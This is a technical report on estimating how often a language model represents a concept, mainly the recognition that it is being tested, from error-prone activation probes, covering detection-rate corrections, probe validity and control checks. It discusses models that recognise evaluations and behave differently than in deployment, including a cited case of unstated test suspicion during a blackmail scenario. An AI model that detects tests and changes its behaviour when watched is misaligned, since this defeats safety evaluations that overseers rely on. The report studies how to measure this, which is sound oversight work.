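# Estimating how often a model represents a concept when the probe makes mistakes

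## What probes detect and why a raw detection rate misleads

As a large language model processes text, its intermediate calculations produce unlabeled lists of numbers. A probe takes these numbers and returns a score or verdict on whether some concept is present in them, such as that a sentence is in the past tense, that a statement is false, or that the conversation is a test. Researchers first used probes mostly to study grammar. More recently, some have run a probe over many transcripts of a model at work and reported the share it flags.

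That share is the detection rate. It usually doesn't tell us how often the model represents the concept, because probes make mistakes, and when the concept is uncommon, most of the flags can be mistakes. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect blood test, and they developed many of the methods for dealing with it.

Much of the interest in such rates comes from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A safety test is informative only if the model behaves during the test as it would in ordinary use, so the share of test transcripts in which the model represents "this is a test" affects how far the result can be trusted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because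 the model too often mentioned being tested. The evaluator counted written mentions, which may be a poor guide because a model can represent the concept without writing about it. In six open-weight models that Heidari and colleagues examined, a second language model acting as judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of outputs, and the judge's scores barely tracked the probe's across prompts (the rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model and at every layer). The weak correlation might mean that the models represented the concept without writing about it, but it might equally mean that the probe was inaccurate. Nobody can tell which without knowing how often the probe errs.

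### From activations to a verdict

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after a given layer as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have contributed. An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer and one token. In the first layer it encodes little beyond the token's identity, and by the last layer one can read the model's next word from it. Probe builders tend to use activations from the layers in between.

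They start from labelled examples. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of short prompts, where one member of the pair told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, subtracted one member's activation from the other's, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction v in the space of activations. The score of any new prompt x is then the projection of its activation a(x) onto that direction:

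s(x) = a(x) · v

In their convention a high score means "looks like ordinary use" and a low one "looks like a test", but the sign is arbitrary.

A common alternative to this difference of class means is logistic regression, which chooses the weights that best predict the labels. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of whether activations reveal errors that a model's stated confidence misses, trained one such classifier at every layer and kept the layer with the best average performance. Both methods produce a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation plus a constant. Researchers restrict the probe to a weighted sum because a more flexible classifier might score well by computing the concept from other information in the activation, and its success would be weak evidence of what the model represents.

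To turn a probe's score into a yes-or-no verdict, someone has to pick a threshold and flag every case on one side of it. The activations do not determine where the threshold should go, and the choice greatly affects the detection rate.

### Other readouts

Several newer methods do the same job as a linear probe by other means, and for purposes of counting they are all probes.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. It learns from unlabelled activations, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stressed, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature stands for. They often do this by reading the inputs that activate the feature most, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. *Position* (2025) defines a feature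 as interpretable if its value rises and falls with the presence of a single concept. An analyst can use the value of such a feature as a probe score.

The Jacobian Lens, the method used in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. It averages, over a thousand prompts, how a small change in the activation would shift the model's later outputs, and uses that average to turn any activation into a ranked list of vocabulary items. During safety tests, the list has included words such as "fake" and "fictional".

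Activation oracles are language models fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) inserts the activations into a prompt next to a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and reads the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the worry that the oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activation and answer from that text, as any reader could.

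Natural language autoencoders describe activations without starting from a set question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. To turn the descriptions into a rate, a grader must then decide whether each one mentions a test, as in the paper's audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

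### Sensitivity, specificity, Youden's J and AUROC

In an invented example, an auditor has 1,000 transcripts, and the model represents "this is a test" in 40 of them (4%). The auditor runs a probe on all 1,000 and gets the following result.

| | Concept represented | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Probe does not flag | 8 | 912 | 920 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

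In practice the auditor sees only the right-hand column. The other two require knowing the truth about each transcript.

Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the probe flags a case in which the model represents the concept, here 32/40 = 0.80. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that the probe leaves a case alone when the concept is absent, here 912/960 = 0.95. The false positive rate is 1 − Sp, or 0.05. Youden's J combines them:

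J = Se + Sp − 1 = 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75

Equivalently, J is the flag rate among cases with the concept minus the flag rate among cases without it (0.80 − 0.05). J is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 when a probe flags both groups equally often, because its flags then give no information about whether the concept is present.

Plain accuracy is a bad substitute for these. The probe in the table classifies 944 of the 1,000 transcripts correctly, but a probe that never flagged anything would classify 960 correctly.

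Sensitivity, specificity and J describe a probe's performance at one threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes how well the probe's score ranks cases before anyone picks a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the concept scores above a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Researchers report AUROC more often than the other numbers, and it is easy to overinterpret. Heidari and colleagues found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of their six models, and below 0.5 at several other layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well ten probes predicted whether a purpose-built model would emit a certain marker, and the best probe reached a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks.

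If we assume, purely for convenience, that the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 has a sensitivity of about 0.18 when the threshold is set for a 5% false positive rate. On the auditor's 1,000 transcripts, it would find about 7 of the 40 real cases and raise 48 false flags. On the same assumption, the probe in the table has an AUROC of about 0.96. Probes can reach that level for some concepts. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), the best probes for review sentiment and for occupation scored between 0.966 and 0.998. But 0.96 is high for evaluation awareness, so the invented example, if anything, overstates how well a probe would do.

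The same bell curves show how much the threshold matters. If the auditor tightens it until specificity reaches 0.99, sensitivity falls to about 0.56 and the detection rate drops from 8% to 3.2%. Loosening it until specificity is 0.90 raises sensitivity to about 0.89 and the detection rate to 13%. The transcripts, the model and the direction v are identical throughout, and the true rate is 4% each time. (The strict threshold happens to land near the truth, but only because some 10 false flags partly make up for 18 missed cases.)

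### The detection-rate equation

A flag can arise in two ways. Either the model represents the concept and the probe catches it, or the concept is absent and the probe errs. Write π for the true rate, the share of cases in which the model represents the concept. The first route has probability Se·π and the second (1 − Sp)(1 − π). No case can take both, so the detection rate p is their sum:

p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

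For the auditor this gives 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.032 + 0.048 = 0.080. The probe flags 8% of transcripts, twice the true rate, and 48 of the 80 flags are false.

Collecting the terms in π gives a form that is easier to think with:

p = (1 − Sp) + J·π

So the detection rate has a floor and a slope. The floor is the false positive rate: if the model never represented the concept at all, this probe would still flag 5% of transcripts. The slope is J. Suppose that a second model has a true rate of 8%, double the first. Its detection rate is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 11%, so a doubling in the truth shows up as a rise from 8% to 11%, and a reader who compares the two raw rates will badly underestimate how different the models are. (Given Se and Sp, one can also run the equation backwards to recover π from p.)

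The raw rate can be too high or too low, depending on how common the concept is. With these error rates, p equals π when the true rate is 20%, and p is too high below that point and too low above it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same crossing point for language models that label harmful posts. The underestimate can be severe when a detector misses many cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an automated judge that looks for defects in customer-service agents' work, illustrates this with a sensitivity of about 0.2. At that sensitivity, a defect rate of 50% would appear as 10% even with no false flags.

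Low true rates are usually the bigger worry for auditors, since the things they look for tend to be rare. At a true rate of one in a thousand, the auditor's 1,000 transcripts contain one real case, and the probe flags about 51. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, found that at such a rate false positives outnumber true cases unless specificity is close to perfect. For a probe with a sensitivity of 0.80, that means a specificity above 0.999. Even at the auditor's true rate of 4%, specificity would have to exceed about 0.967 for most flags to be correct.

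### Why a larger sample does not help

The auditor's 8% is subject to random error, since another 1,000 transcripts from the same source would give a slightly different count. The usual 95% interval runs from about 6.3% to 9.7%. With 100,000 transcripts, it would shrink to roughly 7.8% to 8.2%. Neither interval contains the true rate of 4%, and collecting more transcripts would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

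The remaining error is systematic, and it is the gap between p and π that the equation describes. A probe's mistakes on individual transcripts, even if they look haphazard, cancel out over a large sample only when false flags and missed cases are equal in number. For this probe, that happens at the 20% crossing point, with 40 of each per 1,000 transcripts. At 4%, there are 960 opportunities for a false flag and only 40 for a miss, so false flags outnumber misses. An auditor who knows Se and Sp for these transcripts can calculate the size and direction of the gap.

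A probe that measures something else is a worse problem, because the calculations can still look correct. In Klein's example, T is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and N is 1 or 0 in the same way for a nuisance attribute, another property that may occur together with the concept. One probe's score equals T and another's equals T + 0.5N. The second score is 1 or 1.5 when the concept is present and 0 or 0.5 when it is absent, so both scores rank every positive case above every negative one and have an AUROC of 1. The AUROC doesn't reflect that the second score also changes with N when the concept is held fixed.

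In the extreme case, the score tracks only N. Suppose that, among the labelled examples, every test prompt is a multiple-choice question and no ordinary prompt is. A probe that detects only multiple-choice formatting will then have a sensitivity and a specificity of 1 on those examples, and the equation will give π = p. But on ordinary traffic, the probe will flag every conversation in which a student pastes in a multiple-choice homework quiz, whether or not the model represents the conversation as a test.

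## Deciding what to count

Researchers use phrases like "the model represents 'this is a test'" for at least four different facts about a transcript, and the four can have very different rates on the same 1,000 transcripts. So far, this report has used the phrase as if it stood for one fact.

### Four meanings of "represented"

Suppose the auditor's 1,000 transcripts all come from one safety test. "This is a test" is then true of every input, so in that sense the rate is 100%. The auditor can state this figure without looking inside the model.

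The concept may also be decodable, meaning that some classifier can recover it from the activations. Suppose the auditor trains a classifier to tell test transcripts from ordinary traffic, and it correctly identifies 900 of the 1,000. The classifier can use any difference between the two sources, such as prompt length. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age in much the same way. A system can have high mutual information with a variable (a strong statistical dependence on it) without any state that represents it.

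In a narrower sense, a model represents a concept only when the concept is active as a judgement about the case in hand. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude declined to blackmail anyone during a safety test and wrote nothing about being tested, but a description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the description is accurate, the activations contained a conclusion about the scenario as well as the clues to it. The 40 transcripts in the running example are cases of this kind.

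Finally, the model may use the judgement, meaning that its output would have been different without it. It may also not use it, since Claude might have declined to blackmail anyone anyway. Suppose the judgement changed the output in 10 of the auditor's 40 transcripts.

| Meaning | Question about each transcript | Invented count out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True of the input | Did it come from a test? | 1,000 |
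| Decodable | Can a classifier recover that from the activations? | 900 |
| Active as a judgement | Does the model treat the conversation as a test? | 40 |
| Used | Would the output have differed without the judgement? | 10 |

A judgement can be active in a transcript where it makes no difference, so active judgements and used ones are counted separately. This is compatible with philosophers' usual practice of tying representation to use, as long as judgements of that kind generally affect what the model does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle be wrong about a given input. Harding applies these criteria to a pattern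 across a whole task, and the information need not change every output. Similarly, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require that a model *tend* to use a representation as it would use a belief.

If a model mistakes an ordinary conversation for a test and the probe flags it, the probe has correctly detected the model's judgement. An auditor who checks the flag against the conversation's origin would still record a false positive. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the possibility of error should not decide what counts as a representation, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Even if that is right, an auditor who wants to count judgements has to include the mistaken ones, or the model's errors will be counted in the probe's error rates.

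Published results rarely give a rate of active or used judgements. When Heidari and colleagues compared their probe with the judge, every prompt came from MASK, an honesty benchmark, so "this is a test" was true of every input, and the judge scored only what the models wrote. The researchers also added the probe's direction to the activations of four models during generation, at sizes up to the average length of an activation. The largest increase in the judge's average score ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 points across the models, on a scale from 0 to 3. Large additions along the direction can therefore change what a model writes, but the researchers did not measure how often the direction affects the output without them.

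Steering that has little effect is also hard to interpret. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering a single layer had almost no effect in three models. But steering three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at once changed its results on three different tasks, and matched random vectors did not. Someone who had tried only one layer might have concluded that the model did not use the direction.

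Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in deployment comes closer to measuring whether a model uses a concept in ordinary runs. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write Python type hints more often in contexts that looked like tests. They then resampled one model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of being tested, and a gap of 7.0% in type hints remained. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3%. The gap measures how much behaviour changes across a whole set of cases, but it does not identify the transcripts in which the model's judgement that it was being tested changed its behaviour.

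### When a decodable error does not predict the answer

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* measured decodability and something close to use on the same activations, with very different results. The researchers gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and silently replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, such as a value that was one too high, ten times too large, or in the wrong unit. A linear probe distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. When the researchers trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on a fifth, the AUROC stayed above 0.91.

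They then looked only at the corrupted problems. The probe did not score higher when the error had turned a right final answer into a wrong one. The AUROC for this distinction was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance. The models' wording didn't help either, since the four instruction-tuned models never hedged.

One reason may be saturation. The probe fired on 96% to 100% of corrupted problems, which leaves little room for it to distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones. But when the researchers had the model redo the corrupted step, the probe fired on only 32% to 39% of problems and accuracy did not improve to match. They conclude that the direction is not necessarily what causes the wrong answers. (The evidence on failure is thinner than the evidence on detection. No model solved more than 31% of the clean problems, so most problems had no right answer for the error to spoil.)

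The study also found that a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 using only the average of the tokens' starting vectors, before any layer had added anything. Much of the signal must therefore be decodable from the digits and words alone, before the model has done any calculation that could detect a mistake. If this probe flagged 30% of an agent's logs, it would be misleading to report that the model knew its working was wrong in 30% of cases.

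Information that the model needs can also go unused. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts that assigned one word to a first key and another word to a second, with filler text after each, and then asked for the first word. On trials where Qwen2.5-3B named the wrong word, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. They call the mutual information between the right answer V and the activation H the available information, and that between V and the model's choice Y the used information. The ratio is the routing efficiency:

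η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

The numerator of this ratio is the information the model's choice carries about V, and the denominator is the information the activation carries about V. The ratio lies between 0 and 1 because the choice depends on the prompt only through the activation, so it cannot carry more information about V than the activation does. A probe's success is evidence about the denominator, but learning about the numerator requires looking at the model's output.

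### Yes, no or neither

Counting active judgements assumes that each transcript either has one or doesn't. Work on truth probes suggests that two categories may be too few. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, define three by how strongly the knowledge K that a model acquired in training supports a statement φ:

- true, if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false, if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
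- neither, if both probabilities fall below their thresholds

To get statements of the last kind, the researchers made up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Across 16 models and three datasets, probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false, even with a procedure that let them abstain. Probes trained on all three classes did much better. The directions these probes found for "true" and "false" were not opposites. Two opposite directions lie on one axis, but the effective rank of this pair (roughly, the number of dimensions it spans) averaged 1.93. The made-up names are a weakness because a probe might respond to unfamiliar words rather than to missing knowledge, and the researchers want further validation of these statements.

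Test awareness plausibly has the same structure. A model might treat a conversation as a test, treat it as ordinary use, or do neither because nothing in the conversation raised the question. Suppose that, of the auditor's 960 transcripts without the concept, 300 contain an active judgement of ordinary use and 660 contain no judgement either way. The probe's 48 false flags could then include 3 from the first group (1%) and 45 from the second (6.8%). An auditor who measured the false positive rate only on clear cases of ordinary use would get 1% instead of 5%. Solving the detection-rate equation with that 1% and the observed detection rate of 8% gives an estimated rate of 8.9%, more than double the true rate.

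Having a judgement may also be a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein distinguish on/off beliefs from credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. A model might have a credence of 1 in "this is a test" in 40 transcripts and 0 in the other 960, or it might have a credence of 0.04 in all 1,000. The average credence is 0.04 in both cases, but in the second the model doesn't believe it is in a test in any transcript. Researchers should therefore specify whether their figure is an average credence or the share of cases with a credence above some cutoff.

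Raw probe scores don't settle what to count, because they are not credences. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad explain, many probes output a distance from a decision boundary, and rescaling that distance to between 0 and 1 does not make it a calibrated probability. A score of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe cannot classify the example.

### Tokens, responses and transcripts

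A probe can score every token, but a report usually needs one verdict per response or per transcript. The choice of unit can change the rate even when every verdict is correct. Heidari and colleagues sampled three outputs for each prompt, and for Olmo3-32B the judge found some sign of awareness in 183 of 3,000 outputs, or 6.1%. The share of prompts with at least one such output could be as low as 6.1%, if all three outputs for each prompt received the same verdict, or as high as 18.3%, if no prompt produced more than one.

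Some tokens in a response are poor places to apply a probe. "The city of Riga is in" is neither true nor false until the country is named, yet Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that binary probes confidently classified the tokens before that point. These probes did substantially worse when they classified the whole sentence by its highest-scoring token. Using only the last token can also fail. In Nemotron3-49B, Heidari and colleagues' probe for detecting tests had an AUROC of about 0.8 at the last token in the earliest layers and was near chance after that, although averaging over all tokens separated tests from ordinary use in the middle layers.

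A common compromise is to read a sample of tokens and flag the transcript if any of them trips the probe. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders applied a rule of this kind to 50 tokens. If each token has probability f of a false flag, and tokens are independent, the probability of at least one false flag among 50 is

1 − (1 − f)^50

With f = 0.1%, this comes to 4.9%, almost exactly the false positive rate of the auditor's probe. With f = 1%, it is 39.5%, so a probe that correctly classifies 99% of irrelevant tokens would flag about two in five transcripts in which the concept never appears.

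The rule can also miss many transcripts that contain the concept. If the concept appears at 0.5% of a transcript's tokens, 50 random tokens have only a 22% chance of including one of them (1 − 0.995^50), so even a perfect token-level probe would have a sensitivity of 0.22. Raising that to 0.80 takes about 320 tokens, but the false positive rate then climbs to 27% even at f = 0.1%. At f = 1%, requiring two flagged tokens out of 50 instead of one lowers the false positive rate from 39.5% to 8.9%, but the chance of sampling two tokens with the concept is under 3%. Looking for repetition among neighbouring tokens may help, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims in their descriptions were more likely to be true when they recurred across adjacent tokens, but a random sample will rarely contain neighbours.

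Tokens in the same transcript are not really independent. If something about a transcript, such as its topic, makes false flags likely throughout, the flags are concentrated in fewer transcripts. In the extreme case, the probe falsely flags either all 50 tokens or none, and the transcript-level false positive rate equals the token-level rate f, 0.1% or 1%. However the errors are correlated, the transcript-level rate cannot exceed 50 times f, which is 5% or 50%. The figures that assume independence are therefore close to the worst case, and the true rates could be far lower.

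Clustering also lowers the chance of finding the concept. Suppose the 0.5% is an average over transcripts, with the concept at 5% of tokens in one transcript in ten and absent from the rest. Fifty random tokens per transcript would then include the concept in about 9% of transcripts, instead of the 22% expected if it were spread evenly across them. That is not necessarily bad, since only 10% of transcripts contain the concept and the sample finds 92% of those. How the tokens are arranged *within* a transcript doesn't matter for a random sample, though it would for 50 consecutive tokens. Because these effects depend on the transcripts, an auditor can't work out transcript-level sensitivity and specificity from token-level figures alone. It is safer to measure them on whole transcripts, with the same aggregation rule.

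The detection rate also depends on transcript length. Ten tokens with the concept make up 0.5% of a 2,000-token transcript, and a sample of 50 tokens includes at least one of them about 22% of the time. In a 500-token transcript, they make up 2%, and the sample includes at least one about 65% of the time. Two sets of transcripts with the same true rate could therefore have very different detection rates because the transcripts in one set are longer.

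The last choice is the population. Under Harding's criteria, a model has a representation relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* criticises this for making such attributions less general, but a rate always depends on the population it is measured in. If the model judges that it is in a test in 4% of safety-test transcripts and 0.5% of ordinary conversations, a pool of 1,000 tests and 9,000 conversations has a rate of 0.85%, which describes neither group.

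### The definition for the running example

The auditor wants to know how far to trust a safety test, so the population is that test's transcripts and the unit is the transcript. An active judgement is the right thing to count, because it could have affected the model's behaviour even where nobody can show that it did. The auditor reads each transcript at one fixed point, just before the final reply, which avoids the any-token rule at the price of missing judgements that arise later. Written out, the true rate π is:

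> The quantity to estimate is the share of the 1,000 transcripts from this model's run on this safety test in which, at the last token before the final reply, the model has an active judgement that the conversation is more likely a test than ordinary use. A transcript counts whether or not the model states this judgement or changes its reply because of it. The judgement counts as absent if the model judges the conversation to be ordinary use or has no judgement either way.

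## Checking that the probe measures the concept

The auditor needs evidence that the probe's score tracks the model's judgement that it is in a test, rather than the multiple-choice formatting or contrived scenario that often accompanies that judgement. High accuracy on labelled examples can't show this. In Klein's example, the scores T and T + 0.5N both had an AUROC of 1, although only the second depends on the nuisance N. Any score T + αN with α between 0 and 1 also has an AUROC of 1, because every case with the concept still scores at least 1 and every case without it scores at most α.

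If scores were this clean, the auditor could still use T + αN by putting the threshold between α and 1. Real scores are noisy, so a shift of α pushes some cases across the threshold, and the detection rate then depends partly on how common the nuisance is. (In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a standard probe labelled more than 94% of deployment prompts in benchmark format as tests.)

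Psychologists face the same difficulty when they want to know whether a questionnaire measures anxiety or something close to it. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the concept it is named after. Two kinds of evidence matter most here. Convergent evidence shows that the score changes when the concept changes, or that it agrees with other measures of the concept. Discriminant evidence shows that the score does not depend on some other attribute when the concept is held fixed.

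The condition "once the concept is held fixed" is needed because models may actually suspect a test more often when they see multiple-choice questions. If they do, even a perfect probe will have a higher average score on transcripts that contain these questions. The probe is wrong only if its score differs between transcripts in which the model's judgement is the same.

### Probes that are equally accurate and not equally valid

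Klein measured how much this dependence can vary among probes with indistinguishable accuracy. Klein tested four pairs, each made up of a concept and a nuisance, on two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. For each pair and model, Klein built 70 standard linear probes from seven layers, using differences of class means, logistic regression and partial least squares. In the training data for the main comparison, the nuisance matched the concept in 90% of texts. For instance, 90% of the restaurant reviews that praised the service also praised the food.

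Klein tested the probe by comparing its scores on each text before and after an edit meant to change only the nuisance. Crowd workers had already written such edits for the restaurant reviews. A language model made the edits for the other texts, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography, or by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation. Two language models compared each pair of texts without knowing which was the edited one, and Klein kept only the pairs that both accepted, between 41% and 93% depending on the setting. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much the score moves when neither the concept nor the nuisance changes.

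The main measure is

CF_N = (average change in score when only N is flipped) / (average score gap between cases with and without the concept)

CF_N is positive when the score moves in the direction expected from the training correlation. A value of 0 means no net shift, and a value of 1 means that flipping the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the concept does. For the noiseless score T + αN, CF_N is α.

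The ranges below cover only the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe, to within 0.01.

| Texts | Concept | Nuisance | CF_N, Qwen | CF_N, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies (BiasBios) | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
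| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

The restaurant reviews gave the worst results. For some of the best "service" probes on Qwen, rewriting only what the reviewer said about the food moved the score most of the way from one service class to the other. The median absolute shift from placebo edits was only 0.01 to 0.06, so the effect isn't just sensitivity to any change of wording.

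These probes can be so accurate because the nuisance agreed with the concept in 90% of the test cases too, so relying on it rarely caused errors. Klein also computed the AUROC on only the reviews where the opinions of food and service disagreed. For the Qwen probes whose overall AUROC was within 0.01 of the best (0.966), the AUROC on these reviews ranged from 0.44, which is worse than chance, to 0.69.

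Choosing the most accurate probe doesn't reliably reduce sensitivity to the nuisance. Across competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and CF_N ranged from −0.61 for the restaurant reviews on Gemma, where more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive, to +0.38 for the biographies on the same model, where they tended to be more sensitive. Convergent evidence didn't identify the better probes either. When an edit changed the opinion of the service, every near-best probe responded by 0.84 to 1.19 times the class gap, including those that responded strongly to food.

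### Reducing dependence on a known nuisance

Most of the dependence comes from the probe's training data. Klein tested two nuisances on Amazon reviews. In natural reviews, negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both. When Klein made each nuisance match the concept in 90% of training texts, the median CF_N of competitive probes was 0.12–0.17 for first-person wording and 0.05–0.06 for negation. A probe can therefore depend on a nuisance that is unrelated to the concept in ordinary text, if the two are correlated in its training data.

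One remedy is to train the probe on examples in which the two concepts are uncorrelated. With such training data, CF_N among near-best probes was within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon settings. The auditor would need equal numbers of tests with multiple-choice questions, tests without them, ordinary conversations with them, and ordinary conversations without them. The remedy worked less well for restaurant reviews, where CF_N on Qwen still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. Individual scores moved even where upward and downward shifts nearly cancelled on average. The median absolute shift was 0.25, while the signed average was 0.07. One reason may be that the model's activations place the two opinions along similar directions (the cosine between them was 0.65 to 0.83, where 1 means identical), so a probe for one also picks up some of the other.

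A second remedy is nuisance erasure. Klein first found how the average activation differs between N = 1 and N = 0 among texts with the same value of T. If u is one such difference, scaled to length one, erasure replaces each activation a with

a′ = a − (a · u)u

and then trains the probe on a′. Comparing texts with the same T is important. When T and N are correlated, the overall difference between N = 1 and N = 0 also contains some of the concept, and erasing that would damage the probe. In the biographies on Qwen, erasure lowered the CF_N of a logistic regression probe from 0.22 to 0.07 with equivalent AUROC. In the restaurant reviews, it lowered it from 0.83 to 0.34, which is a large improvement but still leaves a third of the class gap.

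Someone who can't retrain the probe can still choose a better one from those available. Selecting by AUROC only on cases where T and N disagree, instead of on all cases, lowered CF_N by 0.02 to 0.15 in the settings where the default choice was sensitive. The average loss of overall AUROC was at most 0.012. This method needs nuisance labels but no edited texts. When T and N always disagree, a score of −N ranks T perfectly, so AUROC on these cases is a stress test and doesn't measure validity.

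Each of these methods deals only with a nuisance that someone has already identified, and Klein stresses that sensitivity to other nuisances remains unknown. The two judges' agreement on which edited pairs to accept was poor to moderate, and two further language models thought that 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits had changed the opinion or a fact, or broken the text. For restaurant reviews, the size of the effect depends on which edits one accepts, although the ranking of the probes changes little. The 90% correlation is realistic for the biographies but artificial for first-person wording. The study covers only linear probes on two fairly small models, so it doesn't show how sparse autoencoder features or activation oracles would do. Klein regards passing such tests as necessary but not sufficient to establish construct validity.

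In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) reached the same general point without edited text, by training probes for an image classifier, ResNet50, on images that lacked the concept. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", they first trained a standard probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then collected images without the concept that this probe wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to distinguish those from other images without the concept. On held-out images, the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes 74%, where chance is 50%.

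The average cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the standard probes for "sink" and "toilet", different objects that appear in similar scenes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. Their visualizations support this, since the "car" probe responded to roads and vegetation. The cosine is weaker evidence than the accuracy because the first probe selected the second probe's training images, which made some resemblance inevitable. Some of the false positives might also have contained animals that share real features with horses.

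### Other checks and what they rule out

Edits take a lot of work, and they test one nuisance at a time. Several other checks can rule out broader explanations for a high score. It makes sense to run the easiest checks first, because there is no need to run the others if the probe fails.

| Check | Explanation that a pass makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| Random labels | The probe is flexible enough to fit any labelling |
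| Random directions | Almost any direction would separate the examples |
| Randomized network | The signal is there before the model has learned anything |
| Input-only baseline | Simple features of the text account for the score |
| Positive control | The method would miss the concept even if it were present |
| Intervention with random controls | The direction affects the output no more than any other |

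**Random labels.** A flexible probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random part of speech and trained the same type of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing the assignments. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network had nearly the same accuracy on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

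Later work questioned what the control task isolates. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that giving each word a single fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language, which makes the control task a different and fairly trivial problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the language model had random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. The control task is also less relevant when a direction is built from a few contrasting prompts and then applied to entirely different texts, as in much work on evaluation awareness. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that the probe's capacity is not the free parameter in that setting, where the choice of prompts may matter more.

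**Random directions.** For such probes, researchers can compare the chosen direction with random ones. Heidari and colleagues drew random directions at every layer of their six models and used each one to score 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark and 100 real conversations. Over ten repetitions, the random directions' AUROC stayed close to 0.5 everywhere, while their own direction reached at least 0.7 at its best layer.

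The average AUROC of random directions must approach 0.5 whatever the activations look like, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4 and a random draw is equally likely to produce either direction. The tight clustering of individual results around 0.5 is therefore informative, while the average itself is not. The check still rules out very little. Benchmark questions and real conversations differ in format, so a direction that responded only to benchmark formatting would also beat random directions.

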